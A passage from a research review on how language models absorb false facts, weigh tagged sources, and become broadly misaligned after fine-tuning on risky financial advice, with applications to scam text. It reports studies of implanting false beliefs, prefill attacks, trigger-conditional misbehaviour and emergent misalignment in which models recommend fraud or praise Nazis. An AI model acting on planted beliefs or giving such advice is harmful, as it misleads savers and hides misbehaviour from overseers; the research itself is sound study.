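The study is best read as a finding about models that are now several generations old, and the closest later work does not repeat its comparison of styles. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) used a similar method to invent biographies and study where contradictions sit inside a model. It trained four models on 1,000 people with two conflicting biographies each and another 1,000 people with one. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in all four models the predictions became more certain until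 the last few layers. In those layers they became less certain again, while the predictions of comparison models trained without contradictions became even more certain. Apparently the four models had stored both facts, and training had not resolved the conflict.

The researchers also tried to make the models switch from one stored fact to the other by copying activity from a comparison model into a single layer. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, this worked for 62% of the invented conflicts but only 43% of conflicts about real subjects. The success rate was also lower for real subjects in the other three models. Results from invented biographies may therefore not carry over fully to real disputes, even outside finance.

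Learning the right answer first also gives a model little protection against later contradictions. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a model that trained on statements contradicting facts it had already memorized. Afterwards, it gave only the right answer for 12% of those facts, only the false one for 29%, sometimes one and sometimes the other for 37%, and neither for the rest.

Tests that involve no training give some support for the preference itself. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) put conflicting claims into the prompts of 13 models. The models favored government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media, unless the less credible source's claim was repeated.

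### What is true and what sounds true

Polished prose makes a claim sound true, so it matters whether a model responds to truth or to plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in OLMo 3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers publish versions saved at intervals during pretraining. Each prompt began with labelled claims that were as true or false as they sounded, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. These examples fit two rules equally well, "say what is true" and "say what sounds true". The model then had to label claims whose truth didn't match how they sounded, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, and its answers showed which rule it followed.

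Models switched back and forth between the two rules during pretraining. One saved version might label the surprising claims well and a slightly later one badly, with no steady improvement. Wen and colleagues found the same behavior in several other tests. In one, the example questions were simple sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either do the next sum or continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining, so a developer watching only those would have missed the drop.

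Noise in the training process doesn't fully explain the swings. One additional training step barely changed the answers, and averaging five saved versions of the model reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and superficial ones compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which prevail. To test this, they continued training OLMo 3 on documents chosen for their effect on the counting test, and the model settled into whichever behavior the documents encouraged. They call the experiment preliminary and did not try it with the truth test.

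The persona hypothesis depends on a model's ability to connect scattered details about an author, and this ability fluctuated too. Given about 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler, the larger OLMo 3 named him around 90% of the time once it had trained on 2 trillion pieces of text, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next.

Post-training does not necessarily even out such differences. Wen and colleagues gave two saved versions of the same model identical post-training, which included some safety examples. They then attacked each version by writing the beginning of a harmful answer for it to continue. The earlier version, which had also done better on their tests of generalization, withstood the attack 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the later one.

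The truth test shows how unreliable a pretrained model's default is when the prompt leaves the task ambiguous. It does not prove that models have no grasp of truth between the good phases, because a model that follows the superficial rule may still be able to apply the other one if a user asks plainly. But a saver asking about a well-written offer depends on the default, as modified by post-training.

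### Scattered bad tips and scam scripts

None of these experiments used financial text, so their results apply to financial advice only by analogy. When one forum user recommends a mining company, another a currency trade and a third an options strategy, no rule connects the tips, so they resemble random errors. If sound guides keep repeating that most savers should hold a cheap, diversified fund, the mathematics results suggest that a model would favor that advice, partly because of a small preference for it and partly because no single bad tip appears as often. The analogy fails when many people promote the same coin, because their tips are no longer independent.

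A scam script looks more like the false algebra rule because it makes the same claims about every scheme. Nothing in these experiments suggests that pretraining would filter out those claims for being false. If the script outnumbered sound advice on some topic in the training text, such as a new token, the model would probably learn the script's answer as the usual one for that topic. It might do so even if the script's numbers varied. If a promoter offers 10% on a small deposit and 20% on a large one, a model can predict the false return from the deposit size on the page. In the multiplication test, right answers lost their advantage when errors were predictable in this way.

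Vote splitting could put sound financial advice at a disadvantage. In the mathematics collections, the right answer was always the same and the errors varied. In finance, good advice depends on the client's age, debts and plans, while a promoter tells everyone to invest now. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data could give "invest now" a higher probability than any single piece of sound advice, even if sound advice were more common overall.

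The biography experiments suggest that a scam written like a prospectus influences a model more than the same scam written like a forum post. The size of this effect in current models is unknown, and a 60 to 40 preference between invented birthplaces is weak evidence for estimating it.

A scam's claims conflict with a lot of other text, a weakness that a false algebra rule may lack. Krestnikov tested something comparable by adding cross-checks from other areas of mathematics to the problems with coherent errors. The correct solution then won 61% to 71% of pairwise comparisons, compared with about half without the checks. This is encouraging, but Krestnikov reports only the pairwise result, which can exaggerate a preference. Scam promoters are also unlikely to put such a cross-check on the same page as their offer.

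The difference between scattered and repeated errors also matters in data cleaning. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on datasets extracted from scientific papers, explains that correct values from several independent sources will outnumber a random error, but an error that spreads from paper to paper can become the majority. Statistics alone cannot then distinguish it from the truth, so whoever cleans the data needs either outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics, or a record of where each value came from. For a scam script copied across hundreds of sites, the outside knowledge could be a regulator's warning, and the record would have to show that the copies came from one promoter.

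## Experiments that mark sources as reliable or unreliable in training

Other researchers have given models a way to tell whether a statement comes from a good source, which the mathematics experiments did not. They attach a name or tag to each statement, make one source right more often than another, and check which source the model follows after training. Most of the facts are invented, so a source counts as reliable if its statements agree with the rest of the training data.

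### Two news outlets that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different accounts of what each chatbot does. For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews reports that it replies to any adjective with its opposite. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which the researchers call demonstrations. Each demonstration agreed with one of the two outlets, and the researchers varied the share that agreed with TechNews.

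They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do. The model had only the two conflicting reports about those chatbots, so the demonstrations could help only by showing which outlet tended to be right.

| Demonstrations that agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews (average of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
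| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

The model nearly always gave TechNews's answer once TechNews was right three-quarters of the time. This is still compatible with frequency matching, since a model that always gives its most probable answer would give the more reliable outlet's answer every time.

In the last row, neither outlet deserved more trust, yet the model chose TechNews 60% of the time. That may be chance, or GPT-3 may have started with a slight preference for a technology outlet on the subject of chatbots. Such a preference couldn't explain the jump from 60% to 92%, but it may have contributed to the other figures, since TechNews was never the less reliable outlet.

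The test also required the model only to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, their early results were inconclusive. A model might likewise repeat what a good adviser wrote about diversification but ignore it when building a portfolio.

### Random tags and two stages of training

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings as source labels, so the model could not already associate them with reliability or unreliability. An early version appeared in 2023. Their main model was Pythia, pretrained and with 2.8 billion parameters.

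The researchers took 4,000 famous people and gave most of them meaningless aliases such as "xyz". A definition started with a six-character tag and linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate documents contained questions and answers that referred to the person by alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen).

In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag were always right and definitions with the other were always wrong. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" matched Cleopatra. If a definition with the unreliable tag linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about "abc" matched somebody else, such as a person who lived in the UK. A model could therefore predict the answers better by using the reliable definitions and ignoring the others.

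The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some tagged reliable and others unreliable. A definition tagged reliable might link "bgn" to Charles Darwin, and one tagged unreliable might link "qwe" to Marie Curie. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted how often its answers fitted the person named in the definition.

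The model's answers matched the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it internalized the unreliable ones less. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training on one set of documents changed what the model learned from the next set, without being designed to.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". They averaged the main results over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although it got fewer of these questions right overall.

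They also varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and internalized a definition according to whether the training answers about that alias supported it. As the tags became more reliable, the gap in internalization between them grew. At 95% reliability, the model internalized the reliable source's rare false definitions more than the unreliable source's rare true ones, even though the training answers showed which were true. If models learn about financial sources in the same way, a publication with a good record could do unusual harm by printing one paid promotion as news.

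### Model size, batch size and word order

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. This is partly because a model can't detect that a definition is wrong unless it has learned the underlying facts, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. With a harder set of questions about films, books and other works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect. The effect also appeared in LLaMA 2 7B. The evidence from T5-3B, which has a different design, was less clear because its accuracy fell during training.

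A model processes training examples in groups called batches and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch. The effect weakened as batches got larger and nearly vanished when one batch contained the whole dataset. Accuracy on everything else also fell, so batch size may not have acted on this effect specifically. The result is also hard to apply to pretraining, where each batch is large but contains only a tiny share of the data.

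The model showed the effect only when the person's name came last in the definition, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A source label may therefore have no influence on a fact when the question reverses the order in which the model learned it.

The effect does not depend on pretraining. A small model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed it weakly, and an image-recognition network showed it strongly once its training data included enough aliases. In the number puzzles, more training questions per alias improved the model's answers to new questions, but correct definitions then no longer made a difference. A model apparently relies less on what a source says when it has plenty of direct evidence. Financial text contains little direct evidence about a new scheme, so source cues could have more influence there.

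### Possible mechanisms and the unfamiliar tag

The simplest explanation is that the model learned what the tags mean, roughly "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by training a model on definitions with the actual words "is" and "is not". The model internalized the "is" statements better when they asked for the name directly, but not when they asked about the person's country or other attributes. In a July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov adds that knowing a tag's meaning does not explain why a model would change what it learns from a statement, since it could use the meaning only to interpret the text it is reading.

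A second hypothesis is that the model may learn in the first stage to retrieve reliable definitions when answering and ignore the others, and then do the same with new definitions. If so, its internal state while answering a question about an alias might reveal which tag marked that alias's definition. The researchers tested this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier of internal states. In the standard word order, the probe failed even though the effect was present, so the model probably doesn't check a definition's tag when it answers.

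The best-supported hypothesis is *gradient alignment*. A gradient is the adjustment that training on an example would make to the model's internal numbers. Between the first and second training stages, the researchers compared the gradients from new definitions with those that would help the model answer questions about the same aliases. The two pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition would therefore also improve the answers, without the model deciding anything when someone asks a question. The distance between the gradients showed no such advantage, perhaps because the reliable definitions produced larger gradients. The cause of the alignment is also unclear.

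One result doesn't fit the idea that models learn to trust good sources. In the second stage, the researchers also gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. When they combined both stages into one, the model did better on the definitions with the reliable tag.

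The first stage may have taught the model mainly to give less weight to text tagged as unreliable. If pretraining has the same effect, it would help against sources whose claims other documents have often contradicted, but not against a new scam site. The operator of an exposed site could also avoid this by renaming the site.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A related test on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, found little sign that it gave more weight to credible sources. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained versions of this model on documents that supported a false claim. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The choice made no difference to how far the model accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance on some tests, which resembles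 the preference for formal text, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Unlike the tag experiment, this test included no earlier training that linked the names to right or wrong answers.

### How researchers measured belief

Slocum and colleagues ran the credibility test as a side experiment in a study of whether a model can come to believe a false fact or only repeat it. For each of 24 false facts, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They then fine-tuned the finished assistant on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible versions of recent events to subtle technical errors and blatantly false claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

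The researchers tested whether a model believed a fact by looking at how it used the fact in other tasks. After training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance. They also tested how the model responded when the false fact was challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns.

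Most implanted facts passed these tests, but the egregious ones often failed under pressure. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, and reasoning that started with one version of a fact rarely changed to the other.

One of the false facts was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The training documents attributed this finding to an invented economist, Elena Marconi. The researchers then asked the model to improve a trading algorithm, without mentioning Fibonacci or Marconi. The model proposed building the theory into the algorithm and cited Marconi's research as the foundation. Some traders do use Fibonacci levels, though their value is doubtful, so a model that hadn't seen these documents might also have suggested them. But the citation of Marconi could only have come from the training documents.

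Models learned false facts after training on roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Whether they learned a claim depended heavily on how plausible it was to the original model. The documents also worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another, while their realism mattered much less. A coordinated promotion campaign can easily produce documents that are direct and consistent.

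### Documents openly marked as false

One experiment in *Believe It or Not* added warnings to the training documents. A short warning at the top said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. When shown such a document and asked whether to trust it, the model easily recognized it as false, but training on the documents still changed its beliefs.

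| What the researchers added to the training text | Resulting belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Short or long warning on documents | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| Warning in example conversations | Weaker for egregious claims, no change for the rest |
| Instruction to pretend, on documents | No belief in egregious claims, weaker belief in the rest on a demanding test |
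| Instruction to pretend, in example conversations | No belief in claims of any category |

Making the warning more conspicuous didn't help. One version announced "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and the model still absorbed the more plausible claims.

In the "pretend" condition, the researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations that opened with the false facts, a statement that they were false, and an instruction to act as if they were true. The assistant in these conversations followed the instruction. When the researchers removed this opening and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer showed the false beliefs.

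Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the model adopt a role, and that training changed this role rather than the assistant's usual character. This fits the persona hypothesis. Similarly, models fine-tuned on bad advice can learn to give it only when the prompt contains a trigger. A simpler explanation is that the model learned the false facts less well because it could copy them from the instruction. But the longer warning on documents also summarized the false story and barely helped, so copying can't be the whole explanation, although it may have been easier in conversations.

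A label can also control when a model mentions a claim without controlling whether the model accepts it. In their standard method, the researchers put a short, meaningless tag at the start of each document and did not train the model to produce the tag. The model then brought up the false fact much less often in unrelated conversations, but still accepted it when the subject arose. A model may therefore have accepted a promoter's claims even if it never brings them up unprompted.

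### What internal states show

A model could learn to give false answers while still representing them as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

That test can miss subtler traces, so the researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to separate false statements from true ones, including true ones implanted in the same way. The probes identified most of the false facts, but failed on all the events dated after the model's original training data and on three of the five false versions of earlier events.

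A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a statement. One of the probes relied partly on signs of hypothetical scenarios and on how ordinary the text seemed. The artificial documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal web pages do, and the probe may have detected that style. Scam pages also have a recognizable style, so a probe that separates their claims from sound advice could be detecting the style rather than the model's judgement about truth.

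Behavior and internal measures can also disagree. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports in *Knowingly Wrong*, a study mainly about how training on falsehoods can cause wider misbehavior. The model's written answers to new questions became about as wrong as its training answers. But when it chose between a true and a false option, it still gave the true one a higher probability. With a truth probe, the kind of wrong answer used in training became harder to tell from the truth. A model that had learned bad financial advice might therefore recommend a scheme in conversation and still reject it in a multiple-choice test.

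Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then implanted false versions of 12 facts using two sets of training data. They generated one set with an instruction to assert the false version and never admit it was false, and the other with a description of a world in which it was true. Unlike in the "pretend" experiment, they removed both prompts before training, so the model saw only the resulting text. It gave the false answer in both cases. After training on the coherent world, most versions of the model also represented the false fact as truer than the real one. The instructed data displaced the real fact less. A consistent story, like the one a good scam supplies, apparently changes what a model represents as true more than bare assertion does, even without a label to distinguish them.

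Learning one falsehood does not stop a model from recognizing others. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In versions of Qwen3-8B that were each trained on one false fact, these words were rare for that fact but still appeared for other false facts. The training did, however, weaken the models' ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. A model that had learned to accept one scam's claims could therefore still recognize a different scam.

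### Why a tag can work where a warning fails

The tag experiments and the warning experiments seem to conflict. Tagging documents with a random string reduced how much of their content a model internalized, but plainly stating that a document was false usually did not. The most likely explanation is that the tags, unlike the warnings, correlated with whether a document agreed with other training data, though nobody has tested this directly.

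In the first stage of the tag experiment, thousands of answers depended on whether a definition was right, so the model predicted better if it used definitions with one tag and ignored those with the other. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes both this result and the news-outlet result as inferences about sources. It proposes that a model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis, which gains support when it would explain other training examples.

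The warnings in *Believe It or Not* offered no such benefit. After the warning, the model still had to predict hundreds of words that treated the false fact as true, and storing the fact helped it predict them. No other document in the fine-tuning data gave the true version, so training did not penalize the model for applying the false one elsewhere. The model could interpret the warning correctly when asked about it, but training did not require it to use that ability.

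Egregious claims fit this explanation. Pretraining had already given the model strong evidence against them, and the warning may have helped it keep the false claim separate from that evidence. When a claim was about an obscure event, the model had little prior knowledge to keep separate from it.

Scale may also explain part of the conflict. The tags produced a small relative difference, and the model internalized even the unreliable definitions to some extent. In the first stage, its answers about those aliases were slightly worse than its answers about aliases with no definition. An effect this small could disappear when 40,000 documents all repeat the same claim. Researchers could separate the two explanations by first training a model on data in which other documents regularly contradict anything that follows a warning, and then repeating the warning experiment with different amounts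 of text. If warnings work only when other documents bear them out, the warning should start to protect the model.

### A scam script inside a regulator's warning

Regulators and journalists often quote the pitches they warn about. On a single page, they might repeat a promoter's claims that a platform holds a license, uses a secret trading method and pays 2% a day, and then say that the platform is a fraud. None of these experiments used such pages, so we can only infer what a model would learn from them.

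The promise of 2% a day resembles an egregious claim. It conflicts with much of what a model has learned about investment returns, so the warning would probably help the model reject it. The license claim is more worrying because it is ordinary and the model may know nothing else about the platform. A label such as "the following claims are false" might do little to stop the model from associating the platform with a license, particularly if many sites copy the quoted pitch.

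A regulator's real warning has advantages over the artificial ones. It usually quotes the fraudulent promotion only briefly and otherwise gives the correct account, whereas the documents in *Believe It or Not* supported the false story throughout. Other pages may describe court cases, frozen accounts and losses that make sense only if the platform was a fraud. For a famous scheme, those pages would describe the kind of consequences from which models learned what the tags meant, but an obscure scheme may have only its own promotion and one regulator's notice.

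If a model learns more from text that has a sign of a reliable source, such as a regulator's name or an official web address, it might also learn more from a promoter's fraudulent claims when the regulator quotes them. The tag experiments don't settle this, because each of their definitions had a single source, while a page that quotes a promoter has two. The model would have to attribute the claims to the promoter and the judgement of them to the regulator.

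These results suggest that anyone writing such a warning should state the truth directly and repeatedly instead of reprinting the pitch under a disclaimer. "This company has no license" gives a model a correct statement to learn. A long quotation labelled "false" trains the model to predict the scammer's words, and the model must also learn that they are false, which the assistant in *Believe It or Not* mostly failed to do.

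## Experiments that fine-tune models on bad financial advice

Training on false documents can change what a model accepts as fact, and training an assistant to give bad advice can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when answering questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice can also cause it.

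### The risky financial advice dataset

Most of the work on finance uses a dataset that Turner, Soligo and colleagues released in 2025 with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The dataset contains 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner's team generated it by prompting Claude or GPT-4o to behave harmfully.

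The advice is reckless but can sound reasonable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which also uses 6,000 financial examples, lists typical recommendations such as putting an emergency fund into volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or concentrating savings in high-risk opportunities. An answer in this style might tell someone with three months' expenses saved that cash is a waste and the money belongs in small technology shares. By the regulators' definitions, this is closer to poor advice than to fraud, because the adviser is not trying to take the user's money.

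To look for wider effects, researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits human values and on how coherent it is. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that Turner's team got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from models with only 14 billion parameters, while 99% of the answers stayed coherent. Rao and colleagues report that the financial dataset had the strongest effect of those Turner's team tested. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers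 from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

These figures may overstate how far the behavior spreads. One of the eight questions is how to make a quick buck, and a model that answers by recommending a gamble is only giving the kind of advice it was trained on. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the topic of the training data.

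### Correct, absurd and plausible advice

Fine-tuning of any kind can disturb a model, so Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including personal finance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 questions.

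Training on wrong advice caused emergent misalignment to a similar degree in every subject, while training on correct advice caused none. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A model can therefore start recommending financial fraud without any financial examples in its fine-tuning data.

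In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This matters for finance, where bad advice often sounds competent. The scoring may explain part of the difference, though, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

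Emergent misalignment may also occur because the training answers carry traces of malice, since a model wrote them under instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers about code, health, law or cars. It still became misaligned in many of these cases, although it had no malicious text to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona".

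### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues also looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into *features*, many of which correspond to something people can recognize. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad advice. They tested these by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the model's internal state or subtracting it while the model writes.

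Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest was most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. The change in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others the researchers examined.

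Wang and colleagues apply the persona hypothesis to fine-tuning. They propose that strengthening the characters who would give bad advice makes the training answers easier to predict, but also brings out those characters' other habits. If this is right, the model represents both what the answers recommend and what sort of adviser would give them.

The toxic persona does not explain every kind of bad advice. Adding it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm did produce factual errors. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement, which responds to fiction that plays down serious events. A promoter might play down risk in a similar way, but nobody has tested the connection.

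Training on bad advice does not seem to erase a model's representation of honesty. In the Llama 3.3 70B experiment, the researchers found a direction for honesty in the original model's internal state and used it to steer the version trained on risky financial data. Two steering methods raised that version's honesty score from 46.2% to 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the original model's score, and roughly halved its misaligned rate.

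### An objection to the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They took 822 chatbot prompts and measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning questions in the original model's internal state. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

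Presenting the same content as programming tasks instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In an Olmo model, risky financial advice and bad medical advice shifted the internal state in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same direction. The similarity between risky financial advice and insecure code was 0.18.

These results are evidence against a single evil persona that takes over the whole model, but they are compatible with several narrower personas, such as a reckless adviser that the model imitates mainly when someone asks for advice. The correlation could also arise because prompts close to the financial dataset tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly. Either way, a model trained on risky financial advice is likely to behave worst on requests that resemble its training questions, which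 are the kind savers ask.

### How much bad advice it takes

Real training data would mix bad advice with good. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, with between 10% and 90% of each set correct. In the finance sets, the incorrect answers were either obviously or subtly wrong. Another model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to new financial questions, and a separate test used questions unrelated to finance.

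The paper contradicts itself about small amounts of bad data. Its abstract says that 10% to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance in the subject, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. The finance figures show what happened:

| Correct share of training data | Poor or dangerous financial answers (obvious errors) | Poor or dangerous financial answers (subtle errors) | "Evil" answers on other subjects (obvious errors) | "Evil" answers on other subjects (subtle errors) |
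|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 67% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When 10% or 25% of the training data was wrong, the models gave no poor or dangerous financial answers. But each figure for financial answers is based on about 100 graded answers for obvious errors and 50 for subtle ones, and a model that gives no bad answers out of 50 could still have a true bad-answer rate of up to about 6%.

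The quality of the good answers fell, which may be what the abstract refers to. The grader rated 92% of the original GPT-4o's financial answers as excellent, but only 12% to 24% of the answers from models fine-tuned on data that was 75% or 90% correct. This does not show that the wrong examples caused the decline, because Ouyang and colleagues trained no model on correct answers alone, and the "100% correct" point in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The style of the training answers could have lowered the grades even if every answer had been correct.

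Models trained mostly on incorrect data made serious errors. One model, trained on data that was 90% subtly wrong, described municipal bonds as essentially risk-free and advised putting most of the money into a single high-yield issue. A finance model trained on data that was 90% obviously wrong told a user to pour water on a pan of burning oil.

The thresholds depend on the subject. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures for code and health but not for finance. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, whereas with code it took 75% bad data. For both subjects, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test. The models that scored zero in the finance table could likewise have changed internally.

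The subject of the good examples may also matter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained two models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, testing each subject separately. Only Qwen3-8B trained with the financial advice became noticeably misaligned. Ouyang and colleagues trained models on half correct and half wrong financial answers, and those models gave no evil answers. One possible reason for the difference is that correct financial answers contradict the bad ones, while chat about other things does not. However, the two experiments used different models and tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

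### Medical mixtures and the effect of reasoning

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests a more detailed set of mixtures in medicine. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, using the same questions each time and varying only the share of harmful answers. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to new medical questions, with reasoning before the answer turned on and off.

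| Harmful share of training data | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 54% | 7% |

When the model answered without reasoning, harm rose steadily with the share of bad advice in the training data, and the test could not confirm any safe threshold. The same model seemed almost unaffected when it reasoned first. Results were similar in a second test, which measured whether the model would decline resources or access that its task did not require. When 75% of the training data was harmful, a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. A company that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could therefore cause it to give bad advice that earlier tests had missed.

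Kaplan found hardly any sign of misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model was probably not concealing bad intentions. One explanation is that the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning and mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence.

Kaplan fine-tuned models on financial advice that was either all risky or all prudent. In Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, the risky advice lowered the share of aligned answers on the resources test by 41 percentage points, compared with 31 for harmful medical advice. The drop in Qwen with reasoning on was only 6 points, and it was no longer clear after Kaplan excluded replies that misunderstood the question. Prudent advice had no detectable effect on this test. Kaplan did not test mixtures of risky and prudent financial advice,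 which might follow the medical pattern.

### When good examples hide bad behavior

Mixing good examples into harmful training data can make a model's bad behavior depend on context, an effect that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call *conditional misalignment* in their paper of the same name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the prompts mentioned the sea. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time after a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time after a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

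The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. GPT-4o trained on data with 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was also told to format them like code.

Further training on good examples also corrects misalignment less reliably than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to almost completely restore the good behavior of a model that was misaligned after training on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that even after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a model could still be misaligned on prompts that resembled code.

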